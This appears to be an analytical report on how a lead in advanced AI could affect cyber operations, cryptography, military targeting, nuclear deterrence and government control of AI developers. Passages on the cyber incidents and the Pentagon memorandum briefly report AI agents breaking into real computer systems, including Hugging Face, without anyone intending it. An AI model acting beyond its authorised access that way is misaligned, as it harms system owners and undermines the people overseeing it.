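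### Why shares of runs are not probabilities

In roughly 50% of the simulations, one bloc becomes 100 times richer than the other, but that share should not be read as a probability. Sytsma drew every number uniformly, which treats each value in a range as equally likely. Because λx ran from −0.30 to 0.50, the choice of range alone produced an intelligence explosion in about 62.5% of the runs. The upper limit of 0.50 comes from a rough estimate that assumes, among other things, that a quarter of the leader's software speed-up survives copying.

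The estimated chance of a hundredfold gap depends heavily on beliefs about λx. About 78% of the explosive runs reached that gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who accepted every other range would put the chance of a hundredfold gap at about 13% if they thought an intelligence explosion had a 10% chance, and at about 70% if they thought it had a 90% chance.

The other ranges are also uncertain. Sytsma had no data for β or ρ and let them run from 0 to 1. The average value of μ corresponds to spending about 5% of GDP a year on AI infrastructure, more than ten times what the world spent on cloud computing in late 2025. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), the field still lacks models with validated parameters for how AI capability changes society.

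The most useful number to measure would be λx. The American lead narrowed in early 2026, which suggests that copying was the stronger force at the time, at least among public models. The crackdown on distillation may have weakened copying since then.

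## Cyber operations and intelligence

Cyber operations may be the first area in which an AI lead matters. Mitre's 2025 question to the US Senate describes a model that would supply a million programmers of top-1% ability "at the touch of a button". If the world has about 30 million programmers, the top 1% is 300,000 people, so the model would more than quadruple the supply of such talent. One company would control everything the model added. By comparison, the National Security Agency (NSA), which breaks foreign codes and protects American secrets, has tens of thousands of staff at its headquarters, according to *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026).

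### What a million programmers could do

Some software mistakes, called vulnerabilities, let an outsider do things the owner never intended. Finding a serious one can take an expert weeks, so experts never examine most code closely. A million AI programmers could read much of the code the world relies on, including old programs whose authors have retired. They could also write repairs, called patches, and check that each one broke nothing else. But they couldn't make a hospital install a patch on a scanner it needs every day.

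A shortage of skilled labour limits how many targets an intelligence agency can pursue. If superintelligence supplied that labour cheaply, an agency could study thousands of minor officials and suppliers as closely as it now studies a few ministers. Defenders could use the same labour to watch every network for intruders.

However, the million programmers would be copies of one model and share its blind spots, so they would find far fewer new flaws than a million different people of the same ability.

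Mitre advised the government to learn what current systems can do and to let national security staff experiment with them on suitable networks. He also wanted it to have plans ready for surprises, such as China getting ahead.

### The offence–defence balance

The offence–defence balance compares how hard it is to attack successfully with how hard it is to defend. If stopping a $1 million attack costs $10 million, the balance favours the attacker. Mitre expected the million programmers to disrupt the balance in cyberspace but did not predict which side would gain.

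A defender has to close every flaw in a program, because an attacker may need only one. But the program's maker can search it for flaws before anyone else sees it. If both sides have equally good models and the program has a limited number of flaws, a careful maker could remove most of what an attacker would find. Better models would therefore favour the defender when software is new and well maintained, and the attacker when equipment is old and nobody updates it.

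A leading developer is in a different position, because for some months it can find flaws that nobody else can. How much that is worth depends on the window between finding a flaw and repairing it everywhere. Suppose a million machines share a flaw, the patch takes 30 days to write, and half of the machines still open install it every *h* days. The number still open *t* days after the discovery is then

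1,000,000 × 2^(−(t − 30)/h), for t of 30 or more.

| Days since discovery | Machines open if h = 60 | Machines open if h = 180 |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| 90 | 500,000 | about 794,000 |
| 210 | 125,000 | 500,000 |
| 330 | about 31,000 | about 315,000 |

The last row corresponds to a lead of about eleven months, which scaling01 forecast for Mythos Preview. Faster patching would protect far more machines than extending the lead by a month or two.

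During the window, the leader can report the flaw to the software's maker or keep it secret and use it against others. It can't easily do both, because rival states often run the same software and a public patch protects their machines too. The patch also shows attackers where the flaw was. Keeping the flaw secret leaves the leader's own hospitals and banks exposed to anyone else who finds it.

### Mythos and restricted access

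Anthropic's Mythos models are the clearest public evidence that AI can do this work. Anthropic reported that Mythos Preview could find and exploit software vulnerabilities on its own. In July 2026, its researchers also used the model to find weaknesses in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps data private. One attack significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed method for digital signatures. Another worked against a reduced version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its kind, which scrambles data in fewer rounds than the full version. Neither attack affected any system in use. But a mathematical flaw can be more serious than a coding mistake because it affects every product that uses the same method.

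Anthropic at first limited Mythos Preview to the defenders in Project Glasswing, who were initially all American, and Britain's AI Security Institute later tested Mythos 5. OpenAI tried a narrower restriction in September, when its Astra model reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), the company planned to release the model widely but initially limit its strongest cyber abilities to trusted testers. This approach lets more people use the model for ordinary work, but it depends on safeguards that can separate the dangerous abilities from the rest.

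Officials and companies expect attackers to catch up soon. In June the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in a statement about AI-enabled attacks that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (NTD, *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*). In August more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, wrote in an open letter that organisations had a "limited window" to strengthen their defences (Axios, *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning*, 2026). Some signatories sell security products and gain from such warnings. But the danger was already visible in July, when OpenAI's models inadvertently hacked the AI company Hugging Face, an incident that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) connected to the letter.

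### AI in intelligence work

Intelligence agencies can intercept far more messages than their analysts can read. AI could transcribe and translate them all, then link a name in one message to a payment in another. Its usefulness would depend heavily on how often it raised false alarms. Suppose 100 messages out of 10 million matter, and a system catches 99 of them but also wrongly flags 0.1% of the others. Analysts would receive about 10,000 false alarms, and only about 1% of the flagged messages would matter. If the system wrongly flagged just one message in a million, about 90% of the flagged messages would matter. An agency with a much more accurate model could therefore learn more than its rivals from the same intercepts.

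Even a superintelligence would have trouble with some intelligence questions. Targets can plant false messages, and analyzing intercepts cannot reliably reveal a decision a foreign leader has not yet made.

Encryption is a more basic obstacle, but it may only delay the reader. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A message is safe from this only if

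m + s ≤ b,

where *m* is the number of years until its sender adopts stronger encryption, *s* is how long the last message sent before then must stay secret, and *b* is the number of years until an adversary can break the old encryption. If a ministry switches in four years and its messages must stay secret for ten, the old encryption has to hold for 14 years. Switching sooner protects future messages but not the ones an adversary has already stored. A state that secretly learned to break a common cipher could read years of its rivals' past correspondence at once.

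### The cryptography discoveries of late 2026

Two developers made a discovery of this kind in 2026. Much of the internet's security depends on mathematical operations that are easy to do but hard to reverse. For example, the RSA system is secure because a computer can multiply two large prime numbers instantly but would take impossibly long to recover them from the result. A large quantum computer could solve that problem, so the US standards agency, NIST, has issued "post-quantum" standards that rely on different mathematics.

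According to VandeHei, the Trump administration and the leading developers began private talks in the summer. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google said they were making much faster progress than expected on mathematics that could help break encryption. The public learned of this on 2 December, when the NSA and two other agencies announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in current use (Matishak and Martin 2026, *Feds*). The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the operators of classified and military networks to immediately speed up their move to post-quantum encryption.

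On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had promptly told the US government and consulted it on what to disclose and when. They restricted access to the findings, withheld their methods, and promised safeguards to stop their models from helping anyone develop new attacks on widely used cryptography. They also moved up their switch to post-quantum standards from several years away to the first half of 2027.

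Nobody has said publicly which algorithms are affected. Johnson (2026) adds in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* that it is also unclear whether the discoveries break the algorithms or only weaken the assumptions behind them. This matters because a standard can remain secure in practice after its mathematical basis turns out weaker than expected, as Knodel (2026) points out in *How to Respond Not if but When*. Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, received a briefing and advised people to assume that anything using RSA or elliptic curves, another common method, needed replacing. He did not confirm what the companies had found.

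Britain's National Cyber Security Centre learned of the discovery from the United States through classified channels. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, called it new and valid (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). Whitehouse saw no immediate threat and did not expect criminals to be able to use it. The agency kept its deadline of the end of 2030 for the highest-priority systems to switch to post-quantum encryption, and Whitehouse stressed that this was not optional. About 70% of British internet traffic already has post-quantum protection.

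These accounts are consistent if the attack is possible but takes a great deal of computing power. VandeHei reports that the companies have not cracked encryption but think they plausibly could with enough computing power. Most criminals could not carry out such an attack, but a state with large data centres might be able to.

### How the developers used the discovery

It is encouraging that the companies told officials and began repairing their own systems. A hostile intelligence service would have paid a great deal for what they knew, and there is no public sign that either company exploited it.

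But the companies first disclosed the weaknesses to the US government, whose lead agency on the matter, the NSA, also breaks foreign codes. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, argues that the American process for deciding whether to reveal a flaw or keep it for spying already favours secrecy. He wants officials to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, with NIST rather than the NSA representing the government. He also asks whether the NSA already knew of the weaknesses. The companies may have deprived it of a source of intelligence if it did, or given it a new one if it didn't.

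Whatever the companies intended, the effect on other countries is similar to the United States gaining a way to attack them. The United States and Britain know the details of the weakness, while most other governments know only that it exists. Those governments' best response is to adopt the new standards quickly, and they at least know to do so from the public warning.

Secrecy also caused alarm at home. Johnson describes a week of increasingly dire rumours that banks and much of the internet might soon be vulnerable. More detail would have calmed some people, but it might also have helped attackers find the flaw.

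### The reported request for a pause

The government may have wanted the cryptography research itself to stop. *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* (Faisal, 2026) summarises a New York Times report that the NSA asked the two companies to halt the work and leave any further research to a small team that coordinates with the agency. VandeHei also reports a request to pause, and says it is unclear whether every company complied. Intelligence officials feared that China might steal the results. But the NSA disputed the reports on 8 December, according to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026).

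The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser, a Turing Award winner, opposes slowing such research. Goldwasser (2026, *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography*) accepts that researchers should be careful about what they publish and welcomes closer work with security agencies. But she argues that people can trust a cipher only after experts have tried hard to break it. She also doubts that mathematics will stay inside one country or a few companies, so an American halt would not prevent adversaries from making the same discoveries. Goldwasser co-founded a company that sells encryption products, but her argument doesn't depend on anyone buying them.

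The risk of theft is the best reply to Goldwasser. If China would otherwise need a year to make the discovery, American research could help it by creating something to steal. A pause would then delay China, but probably not for long enough, because Chinese models are only months behind and Britain's deadline for repairing its most important systems is four years away. A long pause would leave defenders unaware of weaknesses that others might find before the repairs were finished. A short pause to secure the findings and decide who may see them is easier to justify.

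Matthew Green, another cryptographer, said in July that there could be no better time for AI to get good at breaking codes, because the world was already replacing its old methods and could still test the new ones (quoted in Willison, 2026). He added that this would not hold if AI undermined all the hard problems that cryptographers rely on.

### The separate lattice results

The advice to switch depends on the new standards being sound. On 30 November, before the government's warning, Anthropic published results about lattices, the mathematical structures behind several of these standards. Many people confused the results with the undisclosed weaknesses, but the two companies say the results are unrelated to them.

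The main result is a method that a quantum computer could use to solve certain lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time, meaning that the work grows much more slowly with the size of the problem than cryptographers had believed. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson concluded in *Now It Can Be Told* (2026) that these problems no longer count as hard for quantum computers in theory, though the method is impractical.

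An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose an old attack on a problem of size *n* takes 2ⁿ steps and a new one takes 2^((log₂ n)⁴) steps:

| Size n | Old attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 | 2^1,024 steps | 2^10,000 steps |
| 65,536 | 2^65,536 steps | 2^65,536 steps |
| 1,048,576 | 2^1,048,576 steps | 2^160,000 steps |

Anthropic's new attack on lattice cryptography works far better than earlier attacks when the problem is enormous, but far worse when it is small. The actual standards use sizes of 256, 512 or 1,024, which are much too small for the attack to be effective (Ryan, 2026, *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*).

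Anthropic gave the results to several outside experts two weeks before publishing them. The Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of cryptographers, found in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack needs vastly more computation than older ones when applied to NIST's standards. The panel expects others to improve the attack and recommends combining methods that rely on different mathematics, so that one discovery can't expose everything. It still advises organisations to keep moving to post-quantum cryptography, because a quantum computer could break today's systems with far fewer resources. *Anthropic research does not threaten post-quantum cryptography, says NCSC* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre also told organisations to keep to their existing timetables.

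The same research gave defenders useful evidence. Anthropic found no better attack on less structured lattices, and some of its results strengthened the theory behind them. If a pause had stopped this work, cryptographers would know less about which replacements to trust.

### Could a cyber lead be decisive on its own?

The wonder weapon that Mitre calls a "splendid first cyber strike" would disable only the enemy's cyber forces, even if it worked perfectly. The enemy might still have missiles, aircraft and soldiers, and strong reasons to use them.

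A perfect strike would also be difficult. Armed forces keep some important systems off public networks, where an attacker can't reach them directly. A more capable model might get in through a supplier or a careless employee, but that takes time and risks discovery. Access can disappear if the owner installs a patch or replaces a machine, so an attacker who has prepared for months may find some routes closed on the day of the strike.

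The attacker also cannot be sure that a strike will work. It can rehearse on a copy of the target, but the copy may lack a manual switch or an old backup that keeps the real system running. If a strike must disable 50 systems and has a 95% chance of disabling each one, independently of the others, the chance of disabling all 50 is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. At 99% each, it is about 61%. A flaw shared by all 50 systems would make complete success more likely, but a single patch could then block the whole strike.

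A superintelligence might overcome many of these obstacles. It could find more routes into each system and build better copies of those systems for rehearsing the attack. But the attacker's leaders would still have to risk their country on a forecast they had never fully tested. A rival that feared such a strike could also spread out its forces and return to paper orders and couriers, which would make its army slower but much harder to disable from a distance.

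A cyber lead is more likely to help its holder win a wider contest than to decide one by itself. The holder could read a rival's plans before a negotiation, steal the rival's research or disrupt its AI projects. It could also blind air defences for a few hours, which would greatly help an air force that was ready to attack in that time. The most dangerous use would be an attack on nuclear command systems, because a state that feared losing control of its nuclear weapons might use them first.

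## Military force and nuclear retaliation

AI could help an army find targets faster, operate weapons that need little human control, and design and build equipment more cheaply. But even a far better army might not be enough against a nuclear-armed state.

### Faster targeting in the war on Iran

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American commanders chose many of their targets with the Maven Smart System, software made by Palantir. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes how the system works. Maven combines radar signals, satellite and drone images, and intercepted communications into one picture of the battlefield. It suggests targets, ranks them, and proposes which unit should strike each one and with what weapon. An officer approves the plan on a screen. After the strike, Maven processes the damage reports and produces a new list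 within minutes. Officers used to consult eight or nine separate systems to do the same work.

Anthropic's Claude has been part of Maven since late 2024, but accounts of its role differ. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude helps identify points of interest and does not directly create targets. Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

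The attackers hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. The White House counted more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in 38 days, or about 340 a day. In July the American commander reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted. But *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that Iran was still attacking American forces in late November, along with the few oil tankers that risked sailing through the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused the speed and scale of strikes with victory.

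The United States also had far stronger forces than Iran, so it is hard to say how many strikes it could have made without AI. Still, the war is good evidence that faster targeting doesn't settle what a government should attack or what would make its enemy give in. A superintelligence might give better advice on those questions than Maven, which mostly speeds up the work of a military staff.

### The school at Minab

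On the first day of the war, an American missile hit a girls' elementary school in Minab. O'Connor reports that it killed 156 civilians, 120 of them children, and other counts are as high as about 175. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November, so AI's role in the strike is still disputed.

The school had once stood inside a Revolutionary Guard compound. Satellite images described by Air Force Times show that a wall separating the two appeared between 2013 and 2016. American targeting records still showed a military site, even though an internet search would have found the school. Former officials quoted in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) said that human analysts had missed the change and that the compound had probably been on a target list that people had compiled over decades.

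Later reports suggested that AI had played some part. In July, sources told CNN that officials had ignored repeated warnings in the Pentagon's targeting software to re-check old intelligence (The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026)). International Business Times UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reported that the unreleased review attributed the strike to reliance on Palantir's system, outdated intelligence, and cuts to the staff who work to prevent civilian harm. Bloomberg reported that Maven had recommended the site. Retired general David Petraeus believes that a human made the final decision (EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026)).

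All of these accounts could be true. People let the record go out of date, Maven may have passed the mistake on, and the officers who approved the strike did not catch it. Faster targeting makes such mistakes more frequent even if the records get no worse. Suppose 0.5% of the records on a target list are dangerously out of date. An air force striking 10 targets a day would make one such mistake about every 20 days, but with 340 targets it would make almost two a day. If a careful check takes three hours, checking 340 targets a day would take about 128 analysts working eight-hour shifts.

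A better model could do much of that checking, if it had the right information. Years before the strike, an analyst had noticed changes at the site and written a note, but the note never reached the people choosing targets because the military's computer systems were not connected. Even a superintelligence would have missed the note if it could read only the targeting database.

### From better models to better armies

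The Pentagon wants to adopt AI much faster. The Department of War (2026), as the Defense Department now calls itself, set out in a memorandum of 9 January 2026 to become an "AI-first" fighting force. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered seven leading projects. One develops AI agents to help run battles, from planning a campaign to carrying out strikes. Another is supposed to turn intelligence about enemy technology into weapons "in hours not years". Hegseth also wanted the newest AI models to be in use within 30 days of public release and wanted contracts to permit "any lawful use" of them.

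The memorandum tells officials to accept that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This judgement is doubtful for an army, because AI agents broke into real computer systems several times in 2026 without anyone intending them to.

If the Pentagon met the 30-day target, it would use up little of the American lead of about four to nine months. But after installing a model, the armed forces face the harder work of connecting it to their data, testing it, training people to use it and rewriting their procedures. Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon's new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026) notes that this was the Pentagon's third such strategy in four years, and that it repeats a four-year-old order to share data. If an air force takes 18 months to reorganise around a new model and its rival is eight months behind, the rival will have an equally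 good model ten months before the air force finishes. The rival could still lose if it reorganised even more slowly.

### Autonomous and cheaper weapons

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without a human operator. Most drones need a pilot and a radio link, which the enemy can jam. A drone that can recognise its target can continue after losing the link, and a few people could send hundreds of them at once. Ukraine already uses semi-autonomous drones, which leave some decisions to people. In Livingstone (2026), *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push*, a Ukrainian drone developer sees the Minab school strike as an example of a familiar danger of such warfare, which is that a weapon working as instructed will still hit the wrong building if someone has given it the wrong target.

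Armies also need enough weapons to hit the targets that AI finds. At one guided missile per target, a year's output from a factory that makes 2,000 missiles annually would last about six days at the rate the US struck targets in Iran. A model might design a cheaper missile overnight, but the factory would still need new tools, parts and test firings.

Pimpale, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, thinks that by the mid-2030s AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold, even without better robots. His evidence includes the financial accounts of two rocket companies, Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace. Research and development makes up 28% of Rocket Lab's spending and 48% of Firefly's, and administration makes up about a fifth at both. The rest, 51% at Rocket Lab and 31% at Firefly, is the cost of producing what they sell.

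These figures support a smaller saving. If AI did all the research and administration for free, the companies would still have 31–51% of their current costs, so their products would become two to three times cheaper. To make them ten times cheaper, production costs would also have to fall by about 70–80%.

Pimpale points out that production includes a lot of engineering work, and that the price of a bought part often reflects its design and testing. For example, a device that tells a satellite which way it is facing can cost over $100,000 but contain only a few thousand dollars' worth of components. A tenfold saving is therefore plausible for specialised electronics, but much less so for fuel, metal and explosives.

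### Second-strike capability

Second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate with devastating force after absorbing a nuclear attack. If two states have it, neither can attack the other with nuclear weapons without inviting its own destruction. The capability depends on how many weapons would survive an attack, so states hide, move or protect them. The United States keeps missiles in hardened silos and on submarines, and also has bombers. Britain relies on submarines alone. Russia and China also put missiles on large trucks.

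In a March 2026 interview with the podcast 80,000 Hours, Sam Winter-Levy, of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, and Nikita Lalwani, a former White House official, pointed out that the United States and South Korea together have about 1,000 times the economic output of nuclear-armed North Korea but little power to coerce it on the issues it cares about most. Even the hundredfold income gap in RAND's simulations might therefore not let a country dominate a nuclear-armed rival.

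Winter-Levy and Lalwani distinguish three ways to undermine a rival's second-strike capability:

1. Destroy its whole nuclear arsenal in a "splendid first strike".
2. Disable the networks that its leaders use to order retaliation.
3. Build missile defences that can stop the retaliation.

### Why deterrence will probably survive

Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. The oceans are vast, seawater blocks radar, and modern submarines are so quiet that they sometimes collide with one another. AI might find faint traces by combining data from thousands of sensors, but it can't recover a signal that no sensor detected. The defender can also jam the sensors, deploy decoys, and keep its submarines in waters it controls. One submarine can carry up to 200 warheads, so an attacker that missed just one submarine might lose dozens of cities.

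Missiles on trucks are easier to find than missiles on submarines because they stay on land, and AI is already good at searching satellite images. But the countermeasures are cheap. Even without AI as good as the attacker's, a state can put netting over its roads, build dummy trucks and move the real ones at night.

An attack on command networks would probably only delay retaliation. The American system has more than 150 parts, and some states' command bunkers are 700 metres underground. British submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which the commander opens if Britain appears to have been destroyed. During the Cold War, the Soviet Union built a system meant to retaliate automatically if its leaders were dead. Winter-Levy considers AI-enabled hacking the largest uncertainty here.

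Missile defence is also difficult. The defender has less than 30 minutes to track and hit missiles that travel at 20 times the speed of sound, and decoys usually cost less than interceptors. Winter-Levy cites a possible American system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. A state could also deliver nuclear weapons by torpedo or smuggle them in.

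Finally, a leader would have to trust the plan. Lalwani imagines an adviser telling the president that an AI system knows the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. The president could not test that claim without starting a war. American restraint during the country's nuclear monopoly in the 1940s suggests leaders may hold back even when the risk is much smaller.

Some strategists think an attacker could succeed without destroying all of a rival's nuclear weapons. Losing two cities is very different from losing 20, they argue, so it is worth being able to destroy most of them. This approach, called damage limitation, has long been part of American policy. It makes a first strike somewhat more thinkable, but in most disputes few leaders would accept losing even two cities.

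### Pimpale's case for a disarming strike

Pimpale made the opposing argument in June 2026. A counterforce strike is an attack meant to destroy an enemy's weapons before they can be used. To disarm a major nuclear power, Pimpale says, an attacker must meet six requirements at the same time:

1. Prevent the defender from launching its missiles when it detects the attack.
2. Find and destroy its nuclear submarines.
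3. Find and destroy its mobile launchers.
4. Destroy all its missile silos.
5. Intercept any missiles that survive.
6. Overcome the taboo against using nuclear weapons.

Pimpale argues that all of this is physically possible but has always cost too much to do at once. If AI made satellites, underwater drones and interceptors ten times cheaper, a leader could afford enough of them. More accurate missiles could also carry smaller warheads, which Pimpale thinks might reduce deaths in the target country from millions to tens of thousands and so weaken the taboo.

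Pimpale adds in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?* that a surprise attack in peacetime would be the easiest kind. Most submarines would be in port and most mobile launchers in their garrisons, so the attacker would have to search for only a few submarines at sea.

This argument has some historical support. The US Navy tracked Soviet submarines well for parts of the Cold War, and a secret American study in 1983 found that, under generous assumptions, a new type of missile might destroy all 1,398 Soviet silos. A country's nuclear forces can therefore become dangerously vulnerable for a time even without AI. But Winter-Levy notes that the Navy was never good enough at tracking submarines to make a splendid first strike possible.

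### Working the cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what one side must spend to counter each dollar the other side spends on a weapon. In Pimpale's example, a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million. The ratio is 10, so a state can defeat its rival's defences by building more missiles. If AI cuts the price of an interceptor to $100,000 and missiles still cost $1 million, the ratio falls to 0.1, and each extra missile costs the attacker ten times what the defender spends to stop it.

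The example assumes that one interceptor always stops one missile. Pimpale puts the accuracy of today's American interceptors at 55%. At that rate, and if each shot is independent, six are needed for a 99% chance of a hit. The table also shows what happens if each missile releases ten cheap decoys that the defence can't tell from the warhead:

| Assumptions | Cost of stopping one $1 million missile | Cost-exchange ratio |
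|---|---|---|
| $10 million interceptor that never misses | $10 million | 10 |
| $100,000 interceptor that never misses | $100,000 | 0.1 |
| Six $100,000 interceptors, each 55% accurate | $600,000 | 0.6 |
| The same, with ten decoys per missile | $6.6 million | 6.6 |

Cutting the price of interceptors to a tenth or even a hundredth helps only if the defence can also recognise decoys. AI might learn to recognise them, but rivals would hide or falsify the test data it would need.

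Interceptors in orbit could hit a missile before it releases its decoys, but at any moment most of them would be over the wrong part of the Earth. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, an online essay, estimates that the United States would need more than 1,600 interceptors to reliably stop one North Korean missile. At $100,000 each, 1,600 would cost $160 million. Pimpale imagines about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. If the number needed rises in proportion to the number of missiles, they could stop about 60 such missiles launched together from one area, and fewer if the missiles climbed faster. That might be enough to stop the missiles left after an excellent first strike, which is all Pimpale's plan requires, but not a full salvo from Russia or China.

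### Time, secrecy and near-perfection

Pimpale estimates that a country would need two to five years to build all this after gaining a sufficient AI lead. Unless the American lead of some months grew much longer, China would have equally capable AI well before the United States finished building, and could use it to make its own weapons cheaper. Pimpale expects the leader to stay ahead because it would use its AI to respond to each countermeasure faster. But he accepts that at some point more intelligence stops helping, because engineers can run only so many experiments.

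The plan also needs secrecy and an enormous amount of equipment. A surprise attack works best against a country whose submarines are in port, but other countries would notice 100,000 interceptors going into orbit. They could respond within days by sending more submarines to sea and dispersing their launchers. The leader might disguise part of the build-up, though a single spy could expose it.

Even a nearly perfect strike might not prevent nuclear retaliation. China has about 600 warheads. If an attack destroyed 99% of them, six would survive. If missile defences had a 90% chance of stopping each one, the chance of stopping all six would be 0.9⁶, or about 53%, leaving the attacker with about a 47% chance of losing at least one city. Warheads on the same submarine survive or sink together, so missing one submarine could leave far more than six.

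*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* takes a position between the two sides, arguing that nuclear weapons mainly give a state time to improve its own AI and protect its arsenal. China could probably use that time well because it has its own AI industry. Russia has a much larger arsenal but almost no AI industry, so its position might slowly weaken. Smaller nuclear powers would be the easiest to disarm. This seems right if the leader's advantage lasts for many years. Over the next few years, Winter-Levy and Lalwani have the better case, at least regarding China and Russia.

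A very fast intelligence explosion could change that. Winter-Levy says the outcome depends on whether AI progress gives the leader a military advantage faster than its rivals can adapt. If it does, the rivals' weapons could be vulnerable for a time. He still expects physical limits, slow bureaucracies and cautious leaders to be obstacles.

### Fear of a future strike

The prospect of a disarming capability could lead to conflict before any country has one. If China's leaders believed that in five years the United States would be able to destroy their nuclear weapons, they would have reason to act now. They could build more warheads, put their missiles on higher alert, threaten American satellites or attack the data centres that support the American lead in AI. American leaders might see these steps as preparation for war and respond in kind.

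Some of these precautions make an accidental war more likely. A state that fears losing its missiles on the ground may plan to launch them as soon as its sensors indicate an attack, but sensors have raised false alarms before. It may also let junior officers launch if they lose contact with the capital. If such changes raised the yearly chance of an accidental launch from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of at least one in ten years would rise from about 1% to almost 10%.

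*Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* suggests that beliefs about technological progress also affect how much risk states will accept when using AI in their nuclear systems. A government that thinks it is falling behind might adopt an unreliable AI warning system because it expects its rival to have a better one.

Rivals can watch a state build interceptors, but they can't see how well its AI analyzes the satellite images it already collects. They could miss a sudden improvement or fear one that never happened. Winter-Levy and Lalwani recommend more contact between AI experts and nuclear planners, and regular communication between rival governments. Lalwani also advises governments to be careful when they talk about racing to build a wonder weapon. Hegseth's memorandum, which Chinese planners can read, calls for "Military AI Dominance" and describes an "AI arms race".

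## Government control of a leading developer

The American military depends on private companies for its best AI models. Segal puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion of federal spending on non-defence AI research in the 2025 fiscal year. The government therefore has to get frontier AI from companies, whether by asking, buying, ordering or taking. The table lists seven ways to do so, from weakest to strongest:

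| Means | What the government gets | Cost in speed | Cost in safety | Cost in accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary testing | An early look at new models | Up to a month before release | Developers can decline | Results can stay secret |
| Procurement terms | Use of a model on agreed conditions | Small, unless a dispute cuts off supply | The army may demand weaker limits | Contracts settle questions that Congress hasn't debated |
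| Export controls | Power to keep a model from foreigners | A sudden stop for customers | Defenders can lose the model too | Officials need not explain themselves |
| Licensing | A veto over release or training | Weeks or months for each model | Unskilled examiners may miss dangers | High if the rules are secret, lower if courts can review decisions |
| Compelled priority access | First call on models and chips | Other customers wait | Officials might order safeguards removed | Courts may step in late |
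| State-led joint project | Direction of the research | Months of reorganisation | No independent team to catch mistakes | Secrecy hides most decisions |
| Nationalisation | Ownership of everything | Lawsuits and departing staff | The same, with fewer people free to object | The state would regulate itself |

Testing, procurement terms and most forms of licensing apply when a company sells or releases a model. They would barely restrain a developer that kept its best system for its own research, even during an intelligence explosion.

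### Voluntary testing

On 2 June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, printed in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It invites developers to give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners. The director of the NSA uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are covered. Officials also help the developer choose the trusted partners.

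The government gets time to study what a model can do in attack and defence before others have it. But the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that developers can decline to take part, that officials may define the covered models too narrowly, and that 30 days may be too short to find the risks. It also warns that hackers may target the sensitive information that agencies collect.

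Another weakness is that the tests measure only cyber skills. A model that could help design a biological weapon or speed up AI research would not be covered unless it was also good at hacking.

The thirty-day review takes between a ninth and a quarter of the American lead, which is about four to nine months. But the developer can keep using the model during the review, so the delay mostly affects its customers.

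Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought the order contained the framework of a workable system but should have made it mandatory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, by contrast, objected that the order relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed ordinary rulemaking. Both criticisms have merit, because a company may refuse a voluntary request, but officials who resent the refusal can use other powers against it, and no published rule restrains them.

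### Procurement terms and the Pentagon dispute

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Anthropic later asked how the Pentagon was using Claude, which made officials worry that the company would try to limit how they used it, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). The Pentagon then asked AI companies to allow their models to be used for "all lawful purposes".

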